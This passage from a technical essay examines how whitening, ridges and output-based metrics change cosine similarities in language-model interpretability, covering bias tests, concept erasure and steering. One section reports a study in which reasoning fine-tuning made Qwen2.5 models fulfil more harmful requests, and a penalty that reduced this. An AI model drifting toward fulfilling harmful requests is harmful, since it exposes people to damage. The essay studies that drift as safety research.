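In the earlier example with three answers, A's nearest neighbour was B or C depending on the unit of length. With the covariance matrix [[4, 1], [1, 1]] for length in hundreds of tokens and rating in points, the whitened cosine is 0.69 for A and B and 0.91 for A and C. The Mahalanobis distances are 1.53 and 1.15, respectively. C is therefore A's nearest neighbour by both measures, whatever the unit of length. C differs from A by 200 tokens, which is one standard deviation of length. B is longer than A but has a lower rating, even though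 length and rating are positively correlated.

### Standardization depends on the axes

Standardization uses the metric V⁻¹, where V is the diagonal part of C. If each coordinate is multiplied by its own factor, its variance is multiplied by the square of that factor, so the rescaling cancels. The changes in variance caused by a rotation do not cancel, which is why standardizing did not fix the problem in Karasan's parallel analysis.

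Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 9 and 1. Standardizing them maps the directions u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) to (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), whose cosine is −0.80. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both new coordinates have variance 5, so standardization divides both by √5 and leaves the cosine at its original value of 0. Whitening gives a cosine of −0.80 with either set of axes.

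Standardization therefore suits a layer of ReLU neurons better than the residual stream of an RMSNorm model. Ordinary cosines in that stream are already unaffected by any change of coordinates that preserves the model's outputs, but standardizing makes them depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Outlier coordinates

Researchers have had good reason to standardize the residual stream. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of four early transformers, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99 per cent of that average. In the final layer, one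 coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A large constant value pushes all cosines towards 1 but doesn't necessarily change which tokens look most alike. To test whether it does, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant coordinates and measured how well cosines computed from the remaining coordinates predicted the original ones.

| Final layer of | Variance explained after removing one coordinate | After removing three |
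|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 23% |
| BERT | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet | 3% | 2% |

For the older word vectors of Word2vec and GloVe, which have no such outliers, the figure stayed above 95 per cent.

Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured the change in the models' predicted probabilities. The outlier coordinates that dominated the cosines had much less effect on the predictions. These coordinates were strongly correlated with a token's position and with punctuation. After standardization, cosines agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity, and the later layers no longer seemed to represent meaning worse than the earlier ones.

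These outliers are real features of the trained networks. They don't result from an arbitrary choice of units, because the dimensions of the residual stream can't be freely rescaled one by one. The argument for removing them is that a measure of word similarity should not depend mostly on position and punctuation. That is a judgement about what the measure is for, and someone studying how a model tracks position might want to keep them.

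### What equal variances cost

After whitening, every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 1, so each of the d components accounts for 1/d of the variance and PCA cannot rank them. Any set of perpendicular axes describes the variance equally well. If an analyst fits the whitening transform on one sample and applies it to another, PCA on the second sample will still produce a ranking, but that ranking reflects only how the two samples differ.

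Equal variances can be an advantage when large ones mislead. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied probes with the usual penalty on squared weights. Let aₖ be a probe's weight on component k of the whitened data. The same probe's penalty on the original data is proportional to

a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + …

so relying on a component with a small variance costs more. Fitting the probe to whitened data removes the λₖ, and with them the dependence on coordinates that Yao and colleagues found in such probes.

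Holstege and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images in which the type of bird usually matches the background. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Whitening the last layer of an image classifier raised this accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardization. Standardization was about 10 points worse than no preprocessing, even though it removes exactly the freedom of scale that such a ReLU layer has. Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a language task where the misleading cue is a negation word, perhaps because that cue does not have a large variance.

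The opposite risk is that a direction has a small variance because it contains only noise, which whitening then amplifies. If a signal has a standard deviation of 1 and a noise direction has one of 0.01, a step of 0.01 in the noise counts as much after whitening as a full unit of signal. Errors in estimating C make this worse. Suppose 768 coordinates are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1, so that whitening should leave them unchanged. The eigenvalues estimated from n samples will still range from about (1 − √(768/n))² to (1 + √(768/n))², by a standard result on random matrices. With 100,000 samples, that range is 0.83 to 1.18, and whitening stretches the most favoured direction only 1.2 times as much as the least favoured one. With 1,000 samples, the range is 0.015 to 3.5 and the ratio is 15.

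The result also depends on the data used to estimate C. The analyst must choose the texts, the layer and the tokens to include, and a sample with many first tokens or punctuation marks will give the outlier coordinates a larger variance. Pooling groups also changes the result, because it adds variance along the difference between their means. Suppose the means of two equally large groups are four standard deviations apart, by the Mahalanobis distance based on the within-group covariance. If another direction has a whitened cosine of 0.5 with the difference of means under that covariance, the cosine falls to 0.25 under the covariance of the pooled data. Some researchers whiten with the covariance of the unembedding rows instead of using activation data, and others whiten activations before training a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds them from a few learned features.

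### Too few samples and the ridge

The covariance matrix C estimated from n activations has rank at most n − 1. If the activations have more than n − 1 coordinates, the estimated variance is zero in some directions and C has no inverse.

One could whiten only the directions that vary. But a step in the proofs of Holstege and colleagues shows that if the n activations used to compute C are linearly independent apart from the centering, the whitened cosine between any two of them is −1/(n − 1). With 600 inputs, every pair has a cosine of −0.0017, whatever the inputs are. Kornblith and colleagues identified this small-sample problem for measures that are invariant to every invertible linear map.

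The usual remedy is to add a small constant ε, called a ridge, to every diagonal entry of C:

uᵀ(C + εI)⁻¹v

Adding a constant ε to each variance changes the weight of a direction with variance λ from 1/λ to 1/(λ + ε), so no weight exceeds 1/ε. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) notes that for images this constant also acts as a low-pass filter, because it limits how much whitening enlarges the smallest components.

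The ridge breaks the proof of invariance. C changes to ACAᵀ under a linear map but εI stays the same, so the two no longer transform together. Even a common factor now matters. Suppose the samples vary only along the first of two coordinates, with a variance of 1, and take u = (1, 0.1) and v = (1, −0.1). With ε = 0.001, the weights are 1/1.001 = 0.999 and 1/0.001 = 1,000, so

cos = (0.999 − 1,000 × 0.01) / (0.999 + 1,000 × 0.01) = −9.0/11.0 = −0.82

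Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 but leaves the ridge at 0.001.

| Activations multiplied by | Ordinary cosine | Whitened cosine with ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.98 | −0.82 |
| 10 | 0.98 | −1.00 |

The ridge is measured in squared activation units, so a value of 0.001 has no fixed meaning across models or layers. With a fixed ridge, the sign of the whitened cosine depends on the overall scale of the activations, which an RMSNorm residual stream does not fix and the ordinary cosine ignores.

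A better choice is to make the ridge proportional to the average variance, as Karasan did when weighting principal components. In the example, a ridge of 0.001 times the average variance gives −0.90 at every scale. Each form of ridge protects a different class of transformations:

| Metric | Cosines stay the same under |
|---|---|
| I (no preprocessing) | Rotations; a common factor |
| V⁻¹ (standardization) | A separate factor per coordinate |
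| C⁻¹ (exact whitening) | Every invertible linear map |
| (C + εI)⁻¹, fixed ε | Rotations |
| (C + εI)⁻¹, ε proportional to the average variance | Rotations; a common factor |
| (C + εV)⁻¹, fixed ε | A separate factor per coordinate |

None of the ridges restores the full invariance of exact whitening. The loss of invariance is negligible when every variance is far above the ridge, and severe when many estimated variances are zero. Holstege and colleagues instead adjust each eigenvalue separately according to its expected estimation error.

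### Whitened tests of word associations

The Word Embedding Association Test measures bias using cosines. It takes two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word's score is its average cosine with the first attribute set minus its average cosine with the second. The effect size d is the difference between the two target sets' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all target words.

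In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran ten such tests on seven embedding models before and after ZCA whitening. They estimated each model's covariance from up to 100,000 words or sentences from Wikipedia, with a ridge of 0.001. Whitening reduced the average cosine between random GPT-2 vectors from 0.997 to 0.001. After whitening, the cosines of the five transformer models had standard deviations between 0.041 and 0.048, not much more than the 0.036 expected for random directions in 768 dimensions.

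Of the 70 combinations of model and test, 12 lost significance, 10 gained it, and the other 48 kept the same status. The table shows some of the effects.

| Model | Targets | Attributes | d before | d after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 | Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | −0.01 | 1.55 |
| BERT | Science, arts | Male, female terms | 0.48 | 1.15 |
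| Word2vec | Male, female names | Career, family | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| Word2vec | Maths, arts | Male, female terms | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| GloVe | European-American, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | The same, with fewer names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.94 | −0.33 |

The losses were concentrated in the three tests of racial bias, where 17 of the 21 results were significant before whitening and 8 of the 17 lost significance after it. No new racial bias appeared. The ten gains were spread over the other categories, including four in the tests of flowers against insects and instruments against weapons.

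These counts need some care because the significance test is one-sided. GPT-2's preference for weapons over instruments therefore counted as no effect, and the reversal of that preference counted as a new effect. Some results were also close to the significance threshold. For a version of BERT trained to separate unrelated sentences, the disease test result became significant as p fell from 0.052 to 0.002, but the effect size rose only from 0.96 to 1.38.

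It is hard to say which set of results is right. In whitening's favour, GPT-2 associated musical instruments with pleasantness more than weapons only after whitening, and people reliably make this association. Whitening also raised the rank correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62. But BERT's agreement with ratings of sentence similarity fell from 0.63 to 0.58, and Word2vec's scores fell slightly on two of three benchmarks. The racial associations have no comparable check, so they may have disappeared because outlier directions had inflated them or because whitening buried them in noise. Ono and colleagues did not vary the reference texts or the ridge, and they recommend reporting results with and without whitening.

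### Reasoning and safety directions

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used whitened cosines to explain why training on harmless reasoning problems can make a model less safe. Such training roughly doubled the share of harmful requests fulfilled by two Qwen2.5 models (3 and 7 billion parameters). At each layer, the researchers computed a safety direction, from compliance to refusal, using 520 harmful prompts. They also computed a reasoning direction, from the model's own incorrect solutions to correct reference solutions, using four sets of mathematics and science problems.

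The whitened cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 onwards in the smaller model and from layer 4 onwards in the larger one, and averaged about −0.13 in the layers Zhu and colleagues consider most relevant to safety. They conclude that improving reasoning pushes activations away from safe behaviour. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.022 in magnitude in the smaller model's 2,048 dimensions and 0.017 in the larger model's 3,584, so −0.13 is six to eight times the chance level. But directions taken from real text are not random, and these two could share differences of style, since the reference solutions have different authors from the incorrect ones and every refusal uses the same template.

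The larger problem is the covariance matrix, which comes from 600 prompts with a ridge of 0.001. Its rank is at most 599, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 1,449 directions in the smaller model (71 per cent) and 2,985 in the larger one (83 per cent). The ridge gives each of these directions a weight of 1,000, whereas a direction with a variance of 1 has a weight of about 1. As in the two-coordinate example, the whitened cosine may therefore reflect mainly the parts of the two directions that lie outside the variation in the 600 prompts, and its sign may depend on the overall scale of the activations. The layer-by-layer tables contain only whitened cosines, so they don't show how much whitening changed the values. Repeating the calculation with more prompts than dimensions, or with several ridges, would test the result.

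Even an exact whitened cosine would not quite match the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, because the two use different readout vectors. If r is the reasoning direction and s is the safety direction, the product of r with C⁻¹s is the change that a step along r causes in the score of the readout vector C⁻¹s. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic way to separate two groups, uses this readout vector. But to measure and penalize drift during training, Zhu and colleagues take the ordinary inner product of each change in activation with s, which makes s itself the readout vector. A change can therefore be safe by one score and unsafe by the other. In the smaller model, the whitened cosine is negative throughout the chosen layers, while the measured drift changes sign from layer to layer.

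The penalty worked as a training method. It cut the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 20 to 10 per cent in the smaller model and from 25 to 11 per cent in the larger one, though the smaller model's result required extending the penalty from 7 layers to 14. These results do not depend on the whitening, but they do not confirm the explanation that motivated the penalty either.

### Whitening within groups

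An analyst can whiten only the variation within groups to avoid equalizing the differences of interest. Let C_w be the covariance around the group means and B the covariance of the means. An invertible linear map A changes these to AC_wAᵀ and ABAᵀ, so the eigenvalues of C_w⁻¹B stay the same. These eigenvalues measure how far apart the groups are relative to the spread within them. They can differ from one another, whereas the eigenvalues of the covariance of fully whitened data are all equal.

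Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, used within-group whitening to study how much the representations of two "timers" overlap. They wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. At each sentence, one timer counts the sentences since the last change of language and the other counts those since the last change of topic. The average activations for three values of a timer define a plane, and Zhang and Marin-Llobet measured the smaller of the two angles between the two timers' planes.

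Across ten language models, this angle averaged 53.9 degrees, compared with 79.7 degrees for unrelated planes in the same 100-dimensional space. Decoding the language timer from the topic plane was 17 percentage points more accurate than chance. By these measures, the timers share part of their representation. Whitening within groups raised the angle into the range for unrelated planes and made decoding from the other timer's plane less accurate. Much of the overlap therefore came from how activations vary around the group means.

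A different test had already suggested that the timers were nearly separate. Zhang and Marin-Llobet removed one plane from the activations and trained a new decoder on what remained. Removing the language timer's plane eliminated 84 per cent of the decoder's above-chance accuracy for that timer, but removing the topic plane eliminated only 1.6 per cent.

The tests disagree because they depend on the metric in different ways. Decoding from a plane requires projecting activations onto it, and the metric determines which component the projection discards. Removing a plane still lets the decoder use every readout vector that gives zero for all directions in the plane, and this set is the same under any metric. The removal test depends on scale only through the decoder's penalty and the initial reduction to 100 principal components, so it is better evidence about which information the activations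 contain.

### Erasing a concept

Removing a concept from activations usually means subtracting the component along a direction v, the difference between the means of two groups:

h − v (vᵀh)/(vᵀv)

This formula uses v as a readout vector to decide how much of v to subtract, so the result depends on the units. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solve the problem in general. They look for the map of the form Ph + b that makes the covariance between activations and concept labels zero while changing the activations as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the solution as

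r(h) = h − C^(1/2) P C^(−1/2) (h − m)

where P is now the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept. In other words, one whitens the activations, removes those directions and undoes the whitening. For a concept with two groups, this simplifies to

r(h) = h − v vᵀC⁻¹(h − m) / (vᵀC⁻¹v)

The readout vector C⁻¹v now determines the amount to subtract, so the formula is consistent under every invertible linear map. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the ordinary projection is the special case with zero mean and identity covariance.

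Belrose and colleagues also show that the erased activations are closest to the originals under every inner product at once, which is surprising because changing the metric usually changes the nearest point. The case of two groups shows why. Suppose we subtract v times the score wᵀ(h − m). The covariance with the concept disappears if wᵀv = 1. Under an inner product with matrix M, the average squared change is

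(vᵀMv)(wᵀCw)

The metric M affects only the factor vᵀMv, which we cannot change. The best w therefore minimizes wᵀCw and does not depend on M.

For v = (2, 1) and the earlier covariance of length and rating, the smallest possible value of wᵀCw is 0.75. The ordinary projection gives 0.84 with length in hundreds of tokens and 0.96 with length in thousands, so it changes the activations more than necessary, and the excess depends on the unit.

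Belrose and colleagues describe a simpler method, Oracle LEACE, for cases where every input's label is known, even when the eraser is in use. It predicts the activations from the labels by linear regression and subtracts the prediction, leaving the overall mean unchanged. For two groups, this moves both group means to the overall mean. The method inverts the covariance of the labels rather than that of the activations, so it avoids the problem of having fewer samples than coordinates.

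LEACE removes only what linear predictors can use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept, and that a linear score may still rank members of one group above those of the other even when the groups' means are equal. A later variant, SPLINCE, also preserves the covariance between the activations and a task's labels, so that erasing one concept does less harm to another.

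Ignoring scale causes a problem here too, because LEACE must remove a direction whose covariance with the concept is tiny just as it removes one whose covariance is large. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which the concept is an entire second embedding and the matrix of covariances between the two embeddings is invertible. The only linear map that makes all these covariances zero sends every activation to zero, so LEACE erases everything, however weak some of the covariances are. For embeddings learned from data, the paper uses a regularized version instead.

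## Inner products defined by what the model outputs

Whitening weights a direction by how much the data vary along it, which can be a poor guide to how the model uses that direction. Timkey and van Schijndel found outlier coordinates that dominated cosine similarities but had little effect on the model's predictions. An alternative is to measure a change in activations by how much it changes the outputs. The outputs don't depend on the choice of internal coordinates, so a metric built from the outputs can be as invariant as exact whitening, without using activation data.

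### The freedom left by the softmax

Let h be the activation that enters the unembedding matrix, and let w_y be the row for token y. The token's score is w_yᵀh, and the softmax function makes its probability proportional to exp(w_yᵀh). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that every probability stays the same under the change

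h → Ah, w_y → A⁻ᵀw_y + b

for any invertible matrix A and any vector b. The two copies of A cancel, and b is the common shift that the softmax ignores. The training loss depends on h and the rows only through these probabilities, so it cannot favour one version over another. The Euclidean cosines between rows do differ between versions, which gives no obvious reason to expect them to reflect meaning.

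An RMSNorm model can change the cosines between its unembedding rows as much as any invertible A could, even though its residual stream allows only rotations and a common scaling factor. The final normalization's gains are applied after the stream is normalized, so one can rotate the stream by Q and then choose any nonzero gains D, which multiplies the normalized activation by DQ. Every invertible matrix is such a DQ followed by one more rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. A model such as Gemma is an exception because it uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and unembedding, so it can't rescale the rows freely.

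### From separable concepts to a metric

Park and colleagues choose among the possible metrics based on what the model's words mean. A binary concept, such as male to female, is a change in one part of a word's meaning that leaves the rest the same, as from "king" to "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English to French and English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

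Suppose the differences between the rows of such word pairs all point the same way, along a vector r. Then rᵀh gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", up to a positive factor, so r is a readout vector. The matching direction v should raise this score without changing the score of any separable concept. For concepts numbered i and j, this means

vᵢᵀrᵢ > 0 and vᵢᵀrⱼ = 0

A causal inner product is a metric M under which the readout vectors of any two separable concepts i and j are perpendicular, so rᵢᵀMrⱼ = 0. The vector Mrᵢ then meets both conditions for vᵢ. If d separable concepts span the space, these conditions determine vᵢ except for its length, and M maps every concept's readout vector to that concept's direction.

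Finding M requires a further assumption. If we draw a token uniformly from the vocabulary, learning that it is French should say little about whether it refers to a woman. Park and colleagues therefore assume that vᵢᵀw and vⱼᵀw are uncorrelated over the vocabulary. Let K be the covariance of the unembedding rows, and let R have the readout vectors of d separable concepts as its columns, scaled so that rᵢᵀMrᵢ = 1. The derivation has three steps:

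1. Perpendicular concepts give RᵀMR = I, so MR = R⁻ᵀ.
2. Uncorrelated scores make (MR)ᵀK(MR) = R⁻¹KR⁻ᵀ diagonal. Call this matrix D⁻¹.
3. Inverting both sides gives RᵀK⁻¹R = D.

The last line shows that K⁻¹ makes separable concepts perpendicular whatever D is. Other metrics also do this, because perpendicularity fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of the d(d + 1)/2 free entries of M. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing the remaining d numbers and set D = I, which gives M = K⁻¹. This treats one standard deviation of each concept, measured over the vocabulary, as equally large. The choice of D doesn't affect whether separable concepts are perpendicular, but it can change the cosine between any others, much as standardization does.

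A vocabulary of four tokens shows how this works. Let the rows be (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "King" and (2, 1) for "Queen". The readout vector for gender is then (1, 0) and the one for capitalization is (1, 1), with a Euclidean cosine of 0.71. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises both log-odds by 1. With each token counting equally,

K = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]] and K⁻¹ = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]

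so the direction for gender is K⁻¹(1, 0) = (4, −4). A step along it leaves the log-odds of "King" over "king" unchanged, and the causal cosine between the two concepts is 0. The result depends on the vocabulary, however. Without "Queen", the same two readout vectors have a causal cosine of 0.5.

Under the change of coordinates A, K becomes A⁻ᵀKA⁻¹, so two products stay the same:

- w₁ᵀK⁻¹w₂ for readout vectors
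- v₁ᵀKv₂ for directions

The metric for activations is therefore K, not K⁻¹. To use ordinary cosines, one multiplies the unembedding rows by K^(−1/2) and the activations by K^(1/2). This whitens the rows but not the activations.

### The test on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested the method on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They collected between 4 and 63 word pairs for each of 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capitalization and pairs of languages. They measured how closely each pair's difference lined up with the average difference for the concept's other pairs. The pairs lined up better than random pairs of tokens for every concept except "thing to part", such as bus and seats.

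Most concepts were nearly perpendicular under K⁻¹. The exceptions were mainly groups of related concepts, such as verb forms and language pairs. To the surprise of Park and colleagues, the ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in this model. But it gave high cosines between word frequency and many unrelated concepts, and it missed the overlap between the English-to-French and French-to-German concepts. In Gemma-2B, it did not reflect meaning at all, while K⁻¹ still worked.

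They then added K⁻¹r to the last activation for 15 prompts that should end in "king". Steering towards female raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next token and "king" dropped out of the top five. The 15 prompts are not independent tests of the log-odds, because adding αv at the last layer changes the log-odds by exactly αvᵀ(w_queen − w_king), whatever the prompt. The experiment therefore checks the same inner products between rows as the earlier comparison, and only the full list of likely tokens depends on the prompt.

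*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers some independent support for whitening the unembedding rows, since a sparse autoencoder trained on them learned coherent features only when they were whitened first. The experiment didn't test whether separable concepts should be perpendicular.

### Would any concepts be perpendicular?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.022 in Gemma-2B. Whitening makes the rows more like random directions by removing the directions that many of them share. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening spreads the tokens out evenly regardless of what the model has learned.

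Golechha and colleagues tested a follow-up by Park and others on hierarchies of concepts. Park and others predict that the vector for a category, such as animal, is perpendicular to the difference between a subcategory's vector and the category's vector, such as mammal minus animal. Golechha and colleagues reran the published code with new categories. They found that the vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of unrelated words gave the same pattern as animals, and so did animal words with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

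Kiho Park replied that the original experiments did lack baselines, and added two. In the first, each category gets a random parent, and the cosine between the parent vector and the difference (category minus parent) is no longer near zero. This follows from geometry: if two vectors of equal length are perpendicular, the cosine between the first and the second minus the first is −0.71. High dimension alone therefore cannot produce the hierarchical result.

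Nesting can produce it, though. Suppose tokens a, b and c are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a made-up category contains all three. If its vector is their mean, m = (a + b + c)/3, then

mᵀ(a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The subcategory containing only a satisfies the prediction whatever the tokens mean, because a is also part of the parent. Golechha and colleagues give this example with sums instead of means. The relation fails for sums, but their argument still holds with means. Using a random parent removes the nesting, so it cannot rule out this explanation. Park's second baseline, which shuffles the unembedding rows among the tokens, is a better test because it keeps the nesting but removes the tokens' meaning.

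The hierarchical relation also did not appear in a related test on whitened activations. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) applies the follow-up's estimator to texts about mathematical structures in two Qwen-based models. The cosine, which should be 0 if the relation holds, was between −0.67 and −0.68 for a concept and its parent, and −0.70 for unrelated concepts. Parent-child pairs were therefore only slightly closer to perpendicular than unrelated pairs.

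Near-zero cosines are therefore weak evidence for the causal inner product, and departures from zero are more informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examine these departures for 28 contrasts between eight languages in three models. They accept that whitening in high dimensions can make contrasts perpendicular, and find that the remaining overlaps follow linguistic similarity. For example, a readout vector for Italian to Portuguese partly separates French from Spanish texts. Overlaps between contrasts that share a language are less informative. If English to French and English to German use the same English words, the two contrasts have a cosine of about 0.5 even when the word vectors are random and of equal length.

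Yao and colleagues see a benefit in stating the metric explicitly, because this turns the dispute into a precise question about which inner product makes the concepts perpendicular.

### Whitening applied to activations

*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tests whether the causal inner product helps carry concept vectors from one language to another. The method multiplies a vector by K^(−1/2) for the first language's tokens, applies the rotation that best aligns the two languages, then multiplies by K^(1/2) for the second language's tokens. The control keeps the eigenvalues of K but replaces its eigenvectors with random ones. The comparison covers 17 models and four language pairs.

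| Method | How often it beat plain rotation |
|---|---|
| Whitening with the true eigenvectors | 50.3% |
| Whitening with random eigenvectors | 51.0% |

True and random eigenvectors did not give significantly different results (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from damping high-variance directions, not from the particular directions used. But whitening had hardly any benefit in either version, since neither clearly beat plain rotation.

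The paper's concept vectors come mainly from differences between mean activations, so the method appears to apply K^(−1/2) to activations. Park and colleagues derive that transformation for unembedding rows, but activations need K^(1/2). Using the wrong transformation can greatly change the cosine between two concepts. In the four-token example, the directions for gender and capitalization are parallel to (1, −1) and (0, 1). Their cosine is 0 under the correct metric K, −0.71 under the ordinary metric and −0.95 under K⁻¹, the metric that results from applying K^(−1/2).

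The null result therefore shows that this method gains nothing from the true eigenvectors of K. It doesn't test whether the causal inner product would help if applied on the correct side, or whether separable concepts are perpendicular. A direct test would swap the two powers of K and keep the random control. The ridge might also hide an effect, because Acharya and colleagues add 0.1 to every eigenvalue of K. If most eigenvalues are much smaller than that, whitening changes little with either set of eigenvectors.

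After the method failed, they examined where concept vectors lie among the eigenvectors of K. They sorted the eigenvectors from high to low variance and scored each concept vector by comparing the cumulative share of its squared length with the cumulative share of the variance. A negative score means the vector lies mostly in directions along which the unembedding rows vary little. The average score was −0.28, and all 17 models had negative scores.

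Random directions also have negative scores, between −0.16 and −0.28, because they spread evenly over all the eigenvectors, while the top tenth of the eigenvectors accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the variance, depending on the model. Comparing concept vectors with random directions therefore gives better evidence than a negative score alone. Concept vectors lay further towards the low-variance end than random directions in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. Acharya and colleagues also report negative scores for linear probes, but the probe score for Qwen2.5-3B is −0.185, against a random baseline of −0.175, so this replication adds little evidence.

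Differences between unembedding rows showed the opposite pattern. In four models, word pairs for a concept had average scores between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with −0.07 to −0.12 for random token pairs. Acharya and colleagues call this a dual geometry and suggest that the network rotates concepts into lower-variance directions as it processes a text. The causal inner product predicts such a contrast without a rotation, because the conversion v = K⁻¹r divides each component of a readout vector by its variance, which shifts the vector towards low-variance directions. Comparing K⁻¹r with the measured difference of mean activations for each concept would show whether this conversion explains the pattern.

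Acharya and colleagues warn that PCA can miss concepts in low-variance directions. Their warning follows directly for PCA on the unembedding rows, but researchers usually run PCA on activations, which may vary a lot along a direction in which the rows vary little. The paper leaves the spectrum of the activations to later work.

A low score means that a step v at the last layer changes the token scores relatively little, because vᵀKv is the variance of those changes over the vocabulary. Steering experiments are consistent with this, although they intervene in earlier layers. Acharya and colleagues split each concept vector into its components along the top tenth (high-variance) and bottom tenth (low-variance) of the eigenvectors and added each part to five models. In Gemma-2-2b, at one strength, the high-variance part raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 4.8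 per cent and the low-variance part by 1.8 per cent. At strengths that left the text usable, the high-variance part did significantly more damage in four of the five models. The researchers set the limit for usable text after seeing the results.

### A metric for each input

The causal inner product gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, but at any point in a text only a few tokens are likely. The Fisher information metric weights tokens by their current probabilities p_y:

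F(h) = Σ_y p_y (w_y − w̄)(w_y − w̄)ᵀ, where w̄ = Σ_y p_y w_y

For a small step δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a probability distribution has changed, is approximately ½ δᵀF(h)δ. F(h) equals K when the model gives every token the same probability, so the activation side of the causal inner product is the Fisher metric for that case.

In the four-token example, suppose that "king" and "queen" each have a probability of about one half and the capitalized words have almost none. Then F is close to [[0.25, 0], [0, 0]]. A small step along (0, 1) hardly changes the output, so its length under F is almost zero, although (0, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length under K.

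The metric extends to an earlier layer as JᵀFJ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix that maps a small change in that layer's activation to the resulting change in h. Any smooth, invertible change of the earlier layer's coordinates changes J and the step in ways that cancel, so the step keeps its length. The metric therefore gives lengths and angles that are unchanged by all of Wentworth's transformations, but only for small steps from one input. Averaging it over a dataset gives a single metric for comparing directions. This average is consistent under invertible linear maps but not under nonlinear ones, because a nonlinear map changes the steps differently at each input.

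Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use the metric at the last layer for steering. The usual method adds a probe β to the activation, which treats a readout vector as a direction. Their method, dual steering, takes a series of small steps Δh that solve

F(h) Δh = εβ

with a small ε. The exact path moves the average row w̄ in a straight line along β. They prove that, when a solution exists, it changes the output distribution as little as possible for a given probe score, as measured by the divergence from the old distribution to the new one. After "He is my", for example, ideal steering towards female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone.

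They compared dual steering with the usual method on Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images and text. When both methods gave the target concept the same probability, dual steering better preserved the total probability of the relevant word or image pairs and the distribution over everything else. When they steered "a photo of one cat" towards dog, the usual method temporarily ranked an image with both animals first, and dual steering did not.

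The usual method did best when the probe was the difference between two groups' mean activations. This makes sense because such a difference is already a direction, so it can be added to an activation without conversion. Dual steering is meant to correct the mistake of treating a readout vector as a direction, so applying it here makes the reverse mistake. The proof also assumes that the probe measures the concept perfectly, even far from its training data.

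Park, Nief and colleagues also criticize the log-odds tests in the 2023 paper, because the log-odds of "King" over "king" can stay constant while both words lose probability to unrelated ones. They therefore measure probabilities in their new tests, but only at the last layer, and leave intermediate layers to future work.

The local metric takes more computation to use than K, which only has to be computed once per model. With k tokens and d dimensions, forming F and solving the equation directly takes on the order of kd² + d³ operations at every step. Park, Nief and colleagues instead use an iterative method that needs about nkd operations for n iterations. For a model the size of Llama 2 7B and 20 iterations, this reduces the number of operations by a factor of over 200. At an earlier layer, multiplying one vector by the pulled-back metric takes roughly a forward and a backward pass through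 the remaining layers.

F is also often close to singular, because a confident prediction puts most of the probability on a few tokens. The equation may then have no solution, so dual steering adds a ridge to F. As with whitening, if the ridge is fixed, the method is invariant only under rotations and no longer under general linear maps.

### The local interaction basis

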